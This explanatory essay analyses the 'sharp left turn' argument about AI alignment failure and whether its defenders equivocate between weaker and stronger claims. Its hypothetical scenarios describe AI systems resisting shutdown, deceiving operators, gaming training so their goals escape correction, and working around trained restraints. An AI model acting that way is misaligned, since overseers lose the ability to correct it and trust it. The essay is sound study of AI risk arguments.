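# Strong and Weak Readings of the Sharp Left Turn, and the Charge of Equivocation

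## The sharp left turn and what it means to equivocate

The "sharp left turn" is a predicted point in the development of artificial intelligence (AI) at which a system's abilities begin to work far outside the conditions of its training but its good behavior does not. Nate Soares, then executive director of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the phrase in a 2022 post, *A central AI alignment problem*. It has since become shorthand for one of the main arguments that people could lose control of advanced AI. Critics accuse those who use the argument of equivocating, or using one expression in two senses. They say its defenders argue for a modest claim, that good behavior may carry over less well than skill, and then draw conclusions that follow only from a drastic one, that good behavior will almost certainly collapse all at once.

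Capabilities are what an AI system can do, such as planning, programming or persuading. Alignment is the degree to which the system pursues what its developers intend and accepts their correction. Generalization is how well what a system learns in training carries over to situations unlike those it was trained on.

Experiments with CoinRun, a simple video game, show that capabilities and alignment can generalize differently. The player starts at the left end of a level and has to dodge enemies to reach a coin. Di Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an AI agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still ran and dodged competently, but it tended to miss the coin and continue to the end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "get to the end" had required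 the same moves, so the agent's score could not distinguish the two goals, and the agent learned the one its developers had not intended. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and also found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere. The agent's skills did not grow during these experiments, so they do not demonstrate a sharp left turn, only that an agent can keep its skills in a new setting without pursuing the goal they were meant to serve.

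### What Soares predicted

Soares guesses that at some point a team will build an AI that generalizes well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that it will more or less single-handedly threaten the entire world. It will probably not need explicit training for its most skilled feats. As its capabilities leap forward, its alignment will prove shallow and fail to generalize with them. Soares compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who passed on their genes, but it gave them hunger and sexual desire rather than any concern for genes as such. When humans became clever enough to reason about reproduction, they kept those appetites and invented condoms.

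He illustrates the prediction with a fictional company called OpenMind. Its staff train AI systems in video games and simulations, and the systems readily follow objectives described in English. They let designated operators remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and answer moral questions as well as any others. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system takes the sharp left turn. The training that improved its reasoning still works in unfamiliar situations, but the training that made it accept shutdown stops working, and the system begins to resist shutdown and to deceive its operators when that is useful.

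Soares summarizes the sharp left turn as "capabilities generalize further than alignment". He means this to apply once capabilities start to generalize really well, which he expects to happen. Very roughly, his reason is that many kinds of training push a system towards the same general skills, while nothing pushes as hard towards the goals people want.

The sharp left turn does not require an AI that rewrites itself, though Soares allows that it could happen that way. He also does not think alignment is unsolvable. He likens it to mastering a scientific field, which humanity has done many times, and he attributes his pessimism to how few people were working on what he considered the hard parts. He named in advance some evidence that would not reassure him, such as language models that do well on moral dilemmas. A technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, and so might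 AI systems that passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he could not specify the thresholds beforehand. He conceded that this was awkward, since people who doubted him were liable to keep doubting until it was too late.

The charge of equivocation starts from the fact that the post's claims vary in strength. The one-line summary is a comparison that would hold even if a system's alignment carried over almost as well as its skills, while the OpenMind story ends in ruin. Soares writes in some places that alignment fails "by default", which leaves room for a remedy, and in others that it "predictably" fails, which sounds like a forecast.

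### Stronger claims, weaker claims and the slide between them

One claim is logically stronger than another if it implies the other but the other does not imply it. "It will rain all day tomorrow" is stronger than "it will rain at some point tomorrow", because if it rained only at noon, the second would be true and the first false. Similarly, if alignment collapsed totally during a leap in capabilities, it would have generalized less well than capabilities, but it could generalize somewhat less well without collapsing.

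A strong claim can never be more probable than a weaker claim that it implies. Evidence for the weaker claim supports the stronger one but doesn't prove it. Suppose that a strong claim S implies a weaker claim W. Someone who learns with certainty that W is true, and nothing else, should raise the probability of S from P(S) to P(S)/P(W). If S began at 10 percent and W at 50 percent, S rises to 20 percent. The logical strength of a claim is also separate from a person's confidence in it. Someone may be 99 percent sure of a weak claim and think a strong one very unlikely.

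*Clarifying Arguments*, part of a University of Minnesota open textbook, introduces ambiguity with a parable Abraham Lincoln told during the American Civil War. A shepherd drives a wolf from a sheep's throat. The sheep thanks the shepherd as a liberator, and the wolf denounces the shepherd as a destroyer of liberty. The sheep uses "liberty" to mean safety from attack, and the wolf uses it to mean freedom to hunt. Neither equivocates, because each keeps to one meaning. A third speaker would equivocate by arguing that liberty is precious, that the shepherd took away the wolf's liberty, and that the shepherd therefore did wrong. The first premise is plausible if liberty means safety from attack, but the second is true only if it means freedom to hunt. Such shifts in meaning are one reason why, as the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* notes, ambiguity makes it hard to tell whether an argument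 in ordinary language is valid. The shift is harder to notice in a phrase such as "alignment will not generalize", whose two senses differ only in strength.

In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named a related maneuver, the motte-and-bailey doctrine, after a type of medieval castle. The motte is a stone tower on a mound, dank but easy to defend. The bailey is the surrounding land, where people would rather live but which is protected only by a ditch or the like. Under heavy attack the inhabitants withdraw to the tower, and they return to the land when the attackers give up. A motte-and-bailey doctrine likewise pairs a bold claim that its proponents want to hold with a dull one that they can defend. Shackel was criticizing postmodernism, and one of his examples is the literary theorist Stanley Fish. When the idea that people construct reality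 was ridiculed, Fish replied that of course the world is real, and that what people construct is the vocabulary they use to describe it. Scott Alexander's blog post *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) helped to popularize the term.

Equivocation is a fault in a single argument, while a motte-and-bailey is a pattern in how people hold and defend a set of claims. A motte-and-bailey does not require an ambiguous word. It produces bad arguments when someone presents the case for the modest claim as the case for the bold one.

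### An earlier charge: the orthogonality thesis

The same complaint had already arisen over another idea in the debate about AI risk, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, in which almost every degree of intelligence "could in principle be combined with" almost every final goal. The words "in principle" make this a claim about what is possible.

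*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that advocates of AI safety tend to use the orthogonality thesis in one cautious sense and two bolder ones. The cautious sense, the "motte", is that almost any motivation could in theory accompany high intelligence, so AI will not necessarily be friendly. The "inner bailey" is that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI. The "outer bailey" is that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated, so alignment is extremely unlikely, because very few of all possible motivations are compatible with human survival. The post argues that the founding papers, by Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong, support little beyond the motte, and it attributes much of the confusion to the name, because many people hear "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated". In an informal poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that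 intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. With different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. These polls are too small and too sensitive to wording to establish how common the confusion is.

One commenter replied that the motte simply is the thesis, and that experts who think alignment is hard add further premises, such as instrumental convergence (the idea that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful, among them resources and their own survival). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, divides the thesis into weak and strong forms in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*. The weak form is that at least one possible agent optimizes for making paperclips. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient. This form is strong only relative to the weak one. It doesn't address how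 likely anyone is to build the agent, so it is still weaker than both baileys.

### A test for the charge

A charge of equivocation between a weaker and a stronger claim holds against an author if:

1. the same author asserts both claims;
2. the support that the author gives reaches only the weaker claim;
3. the conclusion that the author draws needs the stronger claim.

An author who argues separately for the stronger claim has not equivocated, even if that argument is poor. The dispute is then about whether the argument succeeds. The stronger claim was merely an unnecessary exaggeration if the conclusion follows from the weaker claim alone.

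A passage that Yudkowsky wrote to the economist Bryan Caplan illustrates the test. Its argument has four steps: AIs are not automatically nice (orthogonality); an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and hide its intentions (instrumental convergence); AI may gain capabilities very rapidly; and therefore unfriendly AI is a critical problem, because AI "by default does things we regard as harmful". A commenter on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objected that this shows only that AI will not necessarily be aligned. The commenter remarked that cars could in principle have any goals too, and that we can infer almost nothing from this about the goals they will have.

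Yudkowsky asserts both a weak claim (not automatically nice) and a stronger one (harmful by default), and his conclusion needs more than a possibility. But he uses two further premises to get from the weak claim to the stronger one, and, as another commenter pointed out, he promises in his next sentence to give additional reasons why the problem might be difficult. The second condition for equivocation is therefore not met, so the charge that he equivocates on orthogonality fails. His premises may still be false, or too weak to support his conclusion.

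In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that instrumental convergence is too weak to support the argument for catastrophe. He separates three claims that discussions of the idea run together. The first is that certain means would help agents with many different goals. The second is that agents are likely to pursue those means. The third is that agents are likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, which does not follow from the first. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he cares about other things as well. He argues that the word "misaligned" is similarly broad. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, but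 nobody would fear it. Thorstad's objection is that the support falls short of the conclusion, which bears on the second and third conditions. To turn this objection into a charge of equivocation, one would have to show that a particular author moves from the weak claim to the strong one without an argument.

A charge of equivocation has to be made against a particular author, because a group of people who hold different views can look like one person switching between them. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* describes three groups that share a label. Group A always defends a sensible claim, group B always defends a crazy one, and group C asserts the crazy claim but retreats to the sensible one when challenged. Only group C is guilty. An outsider who lumps the groups together will think they all switch claims, and once the outsider has decided that every moderate statement is "just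 the motte", no quotation can clear anyone. *Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation* makes much the same diagnosis, and *Mob and Bailey* (2023) recommends talking to specific people. A commenter on *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* proposed a stricter standard, under which the same person must shift within one work or between works that are meant to be consistent with each other. By that standard, an author who changes position over several years has not equivocated, unless the author presents the old and new positions as the same.

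Readers can be just as misled when nobody has equivocated. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* (2025), a response to the debate over Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), borrows the term "hedge drift" for one way this happens. Someone states a claim with caveats, and the caveats get lost as other people repeat it. The audience ends up believing the stronger version because of arguments for the cautious one. According to the older post that explains the term, a person who can foresee the drift and easily prevent it, but does nothing, comes close to intellectual dishonesty. That failing would be different from equivocation, and the evidence for it would have to come from retellings that the author left uncorrected.

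## The weak and strong readings, taken apart

Soares's post bundles several predictions together, and in August 2022 four researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to separate them. Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, treat the sharp left turn as a threat model, which is an account of how a particular harm could come about. They divide it into three main claims and two optional ones that would make it more dangerous:

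- Claim 1: an AI system's capabilities will generalize far, to many domains.
- Claim 1a (optional): the system's skills in separate fields will make this advance together, not one after another.
- Claim 1b (optional): the advance will come as a sudden jump, not as a smooth rise.
- Claim 2: alignment techniques that used to work will fail during the transition.
- Claim 3: people will be unable to intervene to prevent the transition or to align the system.

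Claim 1 concerns a system that performs well in domains nobody optimized or tuned it for. Nobody is likely to train an AI specifically to disempower humanity, so a system able to do so would have to gain that ability through broadly useful skills. Krakovna and colleagues word the claim as a statement about what exists ("There is an AI system that"). A commenter on their post suggested making it clearer that people are likely to find and build such a system, not just that one is possible. Disputes about the orthogonality thesis depend on the same difference between what is possible and what is likely.

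Most of the proposed mechanisms for claim 1 involve a system that learns outside its training process, much as human culture develops outside genetic evolution, and faster. For example, the AI might write documents for itself and build on them, or training might produce a general learning method that replaces a collection of specialized tricks.

The optional claims are about timing. If capabilities in all domains rose together, developers could not deal with dangerous skills one at a time. A jump could occur even if every individual skill improved steadily. Suppose a system is getting better at planning, programming and persuasion but does not understand its own situation, including what it is and how people train and deploy it. Once it does, it can use that understanding in its plans, and all its other skills become more effective. Krakovna and colleagues call this a capability overhang.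 Since they list the jump as optional, a sharp left turn in their sense need not be sudden.

Claim 2 is the only one about alignment itself. Krakovna and colleagues explain that techniques suited to earlier versions of the technology will not work for the new version, either because its capability comes from something new or because more of the same has raised it to a qualitatively higher level. Developers would then need a different kind of technique. The post proposes mechanisms for claims 1 and 1b but leaves those for claim 2 to a sequel.

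The failure to intervene predicted in claim 3 could happen in two ways. People might not notice the transition, because it is too fast or because they are not paying attention. Or they might notice it but fail to make enough progress on alignment in time. The second failure could happen even if the transition is slow, since people could watch alignment deteriorate for years without finding a remedy.

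In a later review of the post, Krakovna still endorsed this list but distinguished two versions of claim 2. In the strong version, existing alignment techniques are fundamentally inadequate for the transition to more powerful systems. In the weaker version, they fail to apply to more powerful systems "in some way". For example, tools for inspecting a network's internal workings might fail to detect deceptive reasoning. Krakovna attributed the strong version to the sharp left turn. She thought the weaker one was probably enough for a broader threat model that DeepMind's safety researchers had pieced together from the literature. She expected that most ways techniques could fail would not involve fundamental inadequacy. The distinction affects the remedy, because a lab can correct its careless use of a sound technique but has to invent a replacement for one that could never have worked on the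 new system.

### Lag, breakdown and collapse

Soares's one-line summary and the DeepMind list yield three claims about alignment, from weakest to strongest:

- The lag claim is that alignment carries over less well than capabilities, by some margin. This is Soares's "capabilities generalize further than alignment", taken literally.
- The breakdown claim is that some alignment methods that worked on weaker systems stop working on stronger ones, at no stated pace. This is Krakovna's weaker version of claim 2.
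- The collapse claim is that at one transition in capabilities, alignment fails broadly and abruptly, before people can repair it. This combines the strong version of claim 2 with the jump and the failure to intervene.

The collapse claim implies the breakdown claim. If alignment fails broadly at some transition, at least some of the methods that had secured it must have stopped working. The breakdown claim in turn implies the lag claim, at least for the behavior that the failed methods had produced, because the stronger system has the skills and lacks that behavior. (A lab with a backup method that still worked might see no lag in the system as a whole.)

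The weaker claims do not imply the stronger ones. A system could perform 99 percent of unfamiliar tasks competently and 97 percent of them as its developers intended. Its alignment would lag behind its capabilities even though no alignment method had stopped working. Or one alignment method could stop working every year, and the lab could replace each of them in time. The breakdown claim would then be true and the collapse claim false.

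*To determine alignment difficulty, we need to know the absolute difficulty* (2023) draws a similar distinction. The post agrees that capabilities generalize further than alignment but denies that this alone shows alignment to be extremely difficult. A student can be better at physics than at chemistry and still be excellent at chemistry. The post argues that we need to know how hard it is, in absolute terms, to build a system that robustly wants to stay aligned as it becomes much more powerful. The author leans towards thinking that this is extremely hard but concedes that no strong argument supports the intuition.

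The same post also gives a reason not to dismiss a small lag. A much more capable system can take many more actions, so a slight flaw in its alignment could have far larger effects than before. If this is right, a catastrophe might not require alignment to collapse. But this claim about how flaws scale with power is an additional premise, and anyone who relies on it has to defend it separately.

### Four scales

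The three claims differ in how much of a system's alignment fails, how abruptly it fails, and whether people can repair it.

| Claim | How much fails | How abruptly | Can people repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | Any amount, however small | Not specified | Not specified |
| Breakdown | At least one method | Not specified | Not specified |
| Collapse | Most or all of it | At one transition | Not in time |

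A prediction can be strong on one of these scales and weak on another. An abrupt failure may be narrow, for instance, if a system suddenly stops accepting shutdown but still respects every other restriction. A broad failure may be slow. Claims 1, 2 and 3 on the DeepMind list, without the optional jump, describe a failure that people do not repair and that could take any length of time. This prediction is stronger than the breakdown claim and weaker than the collapse claim. Evidence that AI progress will be gradual would count much less against it than against the collapse claim.

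Whether people can repair a failure also depends on how powerful the system is when it happens. *It matters when the first sharp left turn happens* (2022) defines a sharp left turn as a point where capabilities generalize beyond alignment, and compares three times at which the first one might come:

- If it came in weak models, developers would see alignment fail in systems that could not do much harm. They could study the failures and would effectively get several attempts at the problem.
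- If it came only in models well beyond human ability, developers could first use superhuman models that were still aligned to help with alignment research.
- If it came near human level, they would have neither advantage. The post considers this the most dangerous case.

The post's author refers to the first sharp left turn, which allows for more than one. Unlike the collapse claim, then, the author's use of the term does not imply that the failure is irreparable. The post also suggests that researchers could deliberately put weak models in environments that encourage alignment to fail, so that the first failure happens while it would still be harmless.

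The fourth scale is probability, and none of the three claims includes one. Two researchers might both be 99 percent sure of the lag claim, while one gives the collapse claim 5 percent and the other gives it 95. They agree about the weakest claim but disagree about the danger. Near-certainty is therefore an additional claim that needs its own support, because an argument that explains how alignment could collapse does not show that it almost certainly will.

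### What Soares's wording settles

Soares mostly claims that alignment fails broadly. He writes that it "falls apart", and in his closing summary he writes that the change ruins the developers' ability to direct the system and "breaks whatever constraints you were hoping would keep it corrigible", meaning willing to accept correction. In one place he makes a narrower claim, that growing capability is "liable to break a bunch of" the system's alignment properties, which would be true even if others survived.

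In his story, OpenMind's staff had trained their system not to convince itself that bad situations were unlikely, and that part of the training continues to work. But avoiding wishful thinking makes a system more accurate whatever its goals are, so it belongs with the capabilities and is hardly an exception to the failure of alignment.

Soares is less definite about pace than the name "sharp left turn" suggests. He writes that alignment fails "in the same stroke" as capabilities leap forward, and that capabilities "quickly improve". The first phrase rules out a long period in which a system generalizes extremely well and is still reliably aligned, but it doesn't specify how long the stroke lasts. Elsewhere he writes that a capable system will "ultimately" override the restraints its developers trained into it, which is compatible with a slow process. He comes closest to giving a timescale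 when he remarks that humanity seems likely to kill itself by accident "within a few years" of having artificial general intelligence (AGI), unless someone takes decisive action to prevent it.

His footnote on recursive self-improvement leaves the pace open too. The most familiar reason to expect very fast change is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems, but Soares says he is not talking about that. He means intelligence that is "general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees lack. He points out that humans outstripped other animals without being able to understand or redesign their own minds. This describes a threshold, which a system could cross slowly.

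He does expect a break with earlier trends. Some people think that many AI systems would advance together, so that none could take control of the future. He replies that human evolution "sharply kinked" curves such as those for airspeed and cargo capacity. But a change that looks sharp on the timescale of evolution can take many thousands of years, so the comparison supports a break in the trend without showing how long it would last in an AI laboratory.

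Soares also writes that alignment is "revealed to be shallow" at the turn. A bridge that can carry cars but not trucks has that weakness before any truck arrives. If alignment is like this, its failure could look sudden without any sudden change in the system's goals. In the OpenMind story, however, the system "starts wanting to avoid shutdown", which describes a change in what it wants. Soares does not choose between the two descriptions. The difference matters for testing because developers could in principle find an existing weakness in advance, but not a motive that has yet to form.

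He writes that developers could solve the problem by keeping a system aligned through the turn, or could "render it aligned afterwards". He also acknowledges that humans have a better chance than natural selection did, because they can foresee the difficulty and adjust how they train the system. He doubts that a repair will come in time, largely because he thinks few people are working on one.

Readers disagreed about how strong a claim Soares was making in the post. One commenter thought he was arguing that alignment is hard and that current approaches do not work. Another replied that Soares was not denying that real effort could make progress. The first commenter then said that "you do not get alignment by default" looked like "a much weaker thesis", and agreed with that thesis.

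His language about probability is strong, but he attaches it to a conditional prediction. Once capabilities generalize in the way he describes, he writes, alignment will "predictably" fail to generalize with them. "By default" adds a further condition, that nobody has found a technical solution. If we assume that a real solution would prevent the failure, the overall probability is:

P(failure) = P(turn) × P(no solution, given a turn) × P(failure, given a turn and no solution)

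Someone who puts these three probabilities at 90, 60 and 95 percent is nearly certain that alignment fails by default, but sees only about a 51 percent chance that it fails at all. Soares gives no such figures, and he calls his picture of how AI will progress "my guess". In another footnote, though, he says that there is "a very large chance of AGI killing us" and that he would call an AGI "safe" if it had less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He is evidently confident about the outcome as well as the conditional prediction, and is not worrying about a small risk with high stakes.

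Soares thus asserts more than the lag or breakdown claim. He predicts a broad failure that coincides with a leap in capabilities, though he leaves its duration open and allows that people might repair it. The step that matters most for the charge of equivocation comes in his closing summary, where he restates his position as the comparison that capabilities generalize further than alignment, then continues, "And this, by default, ruins your ability to direct the AGI". The first claim alone does not imply the second, because alignment could generalize less far than capabilities and still far enough for people to direct the AGI. Soares therefore asserts both a weaker and a stronger claim, which is the first condition for equivocation. Whether he meets the second condition depends on why he expects a failure rather than only a gap.

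### How other people use the term

The *Sharp Left Turn* entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, gives a short definition that is close to the breakdown claim. It describes a scenario in which a system's capabilities generalize across many domains, but alignment properties that held earlier in training fail to generalize to the new domains. It doesn't specify how quickly this would happen or how likely it is.

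Critics have sometimes argued against a much faster scenario than the forum's. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) tries to rebut the argument that AI capabilities will explode over a tiny stretch of training, just as human civilization exploded over a tiny stretch of evolutionary time. Even if Pope is right that evolution gives no reason to expect this, the forum's scenario could still come true. A supporter who answered Pope by citing the forum's definition would be retreating to a weaker claim, unless that had been the supporter's position all along.

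A reviewer on the discussion site LessWrong complained that people were reading Soares's post too weakly. The reviewer described the *Sharp Left Turn* thesis as a view about the mechanism that would produce systems whose capabilities have generalized more than their alignment, "not a simple observation" that this has happened. The reviewer was surprised by how many people in the field had read the post and missed this.

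The comment illustrates the mechanism with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior. At first the network contains a loose collection of algorithms and rules of thumb that together roughly pursue certain goals. Training keeps adjusting the network towards whatever scores better, and a more coherent, goal-directed system would score better. But such a system would store its goals differently, so the adjustments favor a more capable system without favoring one that has the old goals. The network could end up with new goals and still perform better than before, so training would not correct the change. The reviewer describes a second route, in which one part of the network is slightly better at pursuing goals than the rest, gains influence with each adjustment, and brings its own goals with it.

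If networks do work like this, the failure would be broad, because training would replace the system's goals as a whole rather than a few trained habits. The pace is unclear. The reviewer allows for a sudden switch, similar to "grokking", where a network abruptly starts to generalize after long training, but describes one part gaining influence in small steps. The reviewer also gives no probability, cites no experiment, and admits to not having worked on the problem or understanding it well. Such a mechanism would give Soares a reason to predict more than a lag, but he would need further argument to show that the failure would also be abrupt and nearly certain.

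### OpenMind under each claim

Soares tells only the drastic version of the OpenMind story. If one of the weaker claims were the whole truth, OpenMind's staff would observe different things.

Suppose first that alignment merely lags behind capabilities. OpenMind's next system starts running chemistry experiments, and it is very good at them even though it never encountered them in training. It almost always stops when an operator tells it to, but now and then it finishes a step first or uses more material than anyone wanted. The staff record more of these lapses than failures of skill. All their alignment techniques still mostly work, and the staff can decide whether the remaining lapses are tolerable.

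If a technique breaks down, OpenMind's staff have a more definite problem. They taught their systems to accept shutdown by having certain characters remove them from games. A more capable system might learn to tell games from reality and stop treating real operators as it treated those characters. Its training against strip-mining might still carry over to real land and resources. The shutdown training could fail in a single new model or deteriorate over five successive ones, and the staff might find a replacement within a month or never find one. The breakdown claim is compatible with all of these outcomes.

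In a collapse, events go as Soares describes. Shutdown training, limits on side effects and obedience to stated objectives all fail at the same transition, and the staff cannot correct the system in time. They may also have little warning. Soares expects earlier systems to score better and better on measures of alignment, which would give OpenMind a false sense of security. The system's deceptions could then hide the turn itself, so the lab's records might look much like those of a lab that had solved alignment.

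The staff could confirm the lag claim by counting lapses, and the breakdown claim by finding a technique that no longer worked. If they found neither, that would be evidence against both claims for the systems tested so far, but much weaker evidence against a later collapse. To judge that risk, they would need some understanding of why their techniques worked and whether the same reasons would apply to a far more capable system.

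The staff of a lab that lost control would see the same events whether the collapse had been nearly certain or much less likely. The difference would show only across many labs. If a hundred labs like OpenMind each built such a system and a collapse were 95 percent likely in each, about 95 would lose control. At 30 percent, about 30 would.

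## The case for an abrupt and general failure of alignment

Soares's post includes a short argument for expecting alignment to fail outright, as well as an argument for a gap between capabilities and alignment. If he had argued only for the gap, he could have concluded that developers will lose control only by equivocating. Yudkowsky made much the same case for outright failure at greater length in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. The early steps of the argument support less than a reader might assume, and the conclusion depends mostly on the later ones.

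### The pull on capabilities

In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points, as a marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. Soares thinks that good capabilities form "something like an attractor well", because many kinds of training teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. An AI learning strategy games and an AI learning to debug software both do better if they check their assumptions and plan ahead. Soares compares the logical structure behind these lessons to the laws of arithmetic, which someone can learn by pooling and dividing apples and then apply to rocket fuel.

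*AGI Ruin* adds a mechanism, in which an AI's false beliefs make its predictions fail and training changes whatever produced those predictions. Yudkowsky concludes that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, and that this core is why humans could walk on the Moon even though evolution had not prepared them for it.

One commenter on Soares's post had looked for such a core in mathematics, ethics and the theory of knowledge, and repeatedly found less of one than expected. Another accepted that accurate thinking has a common structure but asked why an AI would learn to pursue goals coherently at about the same time as it became superhuman at science. The commenter drew an analogy with matter and energy, which are fundamentally the same thing, although people who learned to harness vast amounts of energy did not thereby learn to create vast amounts of matter. This second objection is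 a serious difficulty for Soares because his later steps concern systems that pursue goals. An AI that was brilliant at chemistry but had no stable aims would have little reason to resist shutdown.

Even if this step succeeds, it supports only the first claim on the DeepMind list, that capabilities will generalize far, and none of the three claims about alignment.

### The missing pull on goals

The well shapes how a system thinks but not what it tries to achieve. Soares calls the goal a free parameter, meaning the rest of the system doesn't determine it, which fits the orthogonality thesis. He then argues that no equally strong well pulls an AI's goals towards the ones its developers prefer.

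Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that reality "hits back" against false beliefs but not against unintended goals. If a goal earns high scores in every training situation, training will not change it, however badly it would turn out elsewhere. The CoinRun agent was a small example, since running to the end of the level scored as well as getting the coin during training.

Good goals may also be much harder to find than capabilities. A commenter on Soares's post compared capabilities to the Grand Canyon and human values to a teacup. Something that lands partway into either can roll to the bottom, but it is much easier to land in the canyon. Another commenter quoted Ronny Fernandez, who argued that ideal agency has a short description while human values and corrigibility do not, so a search is much more likely to find some general intelligence than one we would be happy to have built.

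One objection is that an AI's understanding of what people want is part of its model of the world, so a goal defined in terms of that understanding could improve as the model does. A commenter on Soares's post suggested that this might create a well for alignment after all, at least if developers aimed the AI at what people would want on reflection. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join the AI company Anthropic, adds a contrast with evolution. Natural selection could not have aimed humans at genetic fitness, because humans had no such concept until recently. AI models learn concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early, from human writing, and Carlsmith thinks this makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives.

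The usual reply is that an AI can know what people want without wanting it. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that an AI's model of the world contains a million concepts, and one of them is what its developers want. Picking out that concept takes about 20 bits of information, since 2^20 is roughly a million, which is far less than describing human values from scratch would take. But a random pick would be wrong 999,999 times in a million, so training has to select the right concept. Training scores can do this only if they distinguish the intended concept from similar ones, such as "whatever the developers will approve of". Yudkowsky argues that they will favor the wrong concept, because human raters make predictable mistakes and the concept that best predicts their ratings includes those mistakes.

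The objection therefore makes the target larger without showing that training will hit it. If Soares is right that capabilities are subject to a pull that goals lack, we should expect the lag claim to be true. But he has not yet given a reason to expect a breakdown, because the lack of a pull would not by itself move goals away from where training put them.

### Why restraints would give way

Soares next argues that an AI that reasons well will have an incentive to get around any training meant to make it accept shutdown or limit its side effects, because survival helps with almost any goal. He calls these trained restraints "patches" and expects the AI to override them, much as someone who masters arithmetic stops making old calculation errors.

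*AGI Ruin* makes the same point about corrigibility, which Yudkowsky calls "anti-natural" for a mind that chooses actions by their consequences, because an AI told to fetch coffee cannot do so once it has been shut down. He reports that researchers at MIRI tried and failed to find a consistent mathematical description of an agent that accepts shutdown but does not seek it. He compares training such an agent to teaching a system that understands arithmetic that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. The system might learn to give that answer on familiar problems, but the exception would very probably fail on new ones.

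The comparison with arithmetic assumes part of what it is meant to show. The answer "555" is wrong by the standards of arithmetic, whereas accepting shutdown is a mistake only for a system that has some other goal and does not value accepting correction for its own sake. Soares himself observes in a footnote that clever humans are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but not to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about genetic fitness. If intelligent minds tend to keep the motives they already have, a willingness to accept correction could also last if it were one of the system's real motives, so his argument depends on training producing a superficial reflex instead.

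The case also depends on how far the pursuit of a goal spreads. *Context-dependent consequentialism* describes a machine that chooses experiments because they help its research project, but whose goal does not lead it to hack into a server for more computing power, even though it could. If developers can build such machines, strong goal-directed behavior need not remove every restraint. Supporters of the strong view expect the goal-directed part to find a way around the restraints that remain. Carlsmith, who takes the worry seriously, calls this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. For example, an AI that will not lie may find a way to gain power without lying.

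If this step succeeds, it supports the breakdown claim by explaining why particular methods would stop working as a system became better at finding ways around them. It also gives some reason to expect a broad failure, since the same incentive would lead the system to work around many restraints at once. It does not show how quickly the failure would happen. But it gives Soares a separate argument for expecting a failure and not merely a gap, so he does not meet the second condition for equivocation on that point, even if the argument is weak.

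### Training that replaces the goals

In Soares's version, a system reasons its way around its restraints. The LessWrong review *Sharp Left Turn* suggested another route, in which training favors a more coherent system without favoring one that has the old goals.

Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, makes many small adjustments in whichever direction most improves the score. Let R(c, g) be the score of a system with capabilities c and goals g. The pressure on capabilities is then ∂R/∂c, the rate at which the score changes as capabilities change, and the pressure on goals is ∂R/∂g. Early in training, a system's goals affect its behavior and so its score. But suppose the system comes to understand that it is in training and that low scores would change its goals. It now has a reason to score well whatever its goals are. If it succeeds, ∂R/∂g falls to zero, and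 training keeps improving the system's capabilities without influencing what it uses them for.

But a zero gradient would preserve the intended goals if the system already had them when it came to understand its training. So the argument also needs the review's other premise, that becoming more coherent changes how a network stores its goals. This reorganization would disturb the goals, and without a gradient, nothing would restore them.

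Whether training favors coherence is disputed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* argues that inconsistent agents waste effort. For example, two people with different destinations who take turns driving will not get as far in any direction as either would alone, and a company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities will keep undoing its own work. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* replies that humans and animals act in rich environments without fixed, final goals, and asks for experiments showing that AI systems become more coherent as developers train them longer or make them larger. The AI Impacts examples show that incoherence wastes effort, but not that it wastes enough for gradient descent to remove it, or that what remains is a single goal.

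If both premises hold, they support the breakdown claim and make a broad failure more plausible than Soares's argument does alone, because a system with new goals has no reason to keep any of its old restraints except to appear aligned.

### Why the failures might come together

The collapse claim also requires the failures to be abrupt, and *AGI Ruin* argues for this more directly than Soares does. Developers cannot train an AI by letting it try to kill people and then correcting it, so they have to train it in safe conditions and rely on the results in dangerous ones. Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only in the dangerous conditions. For instance, an AI cannot seriously consider overpowering its developers until it has the option. He expects other problems to return after a first patch has suppressed them.

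He also roughly estimates how many problems would appear late. One problem is that an AI might behave well in order to deceive its developers. If we know nothing else, he suggests, we can guess that this problem arises midway through the sequence, so about half of all the problems would first appear in systems that might already be hiding things. He says this is a guess made from ignorance, and the true share could be far from half.

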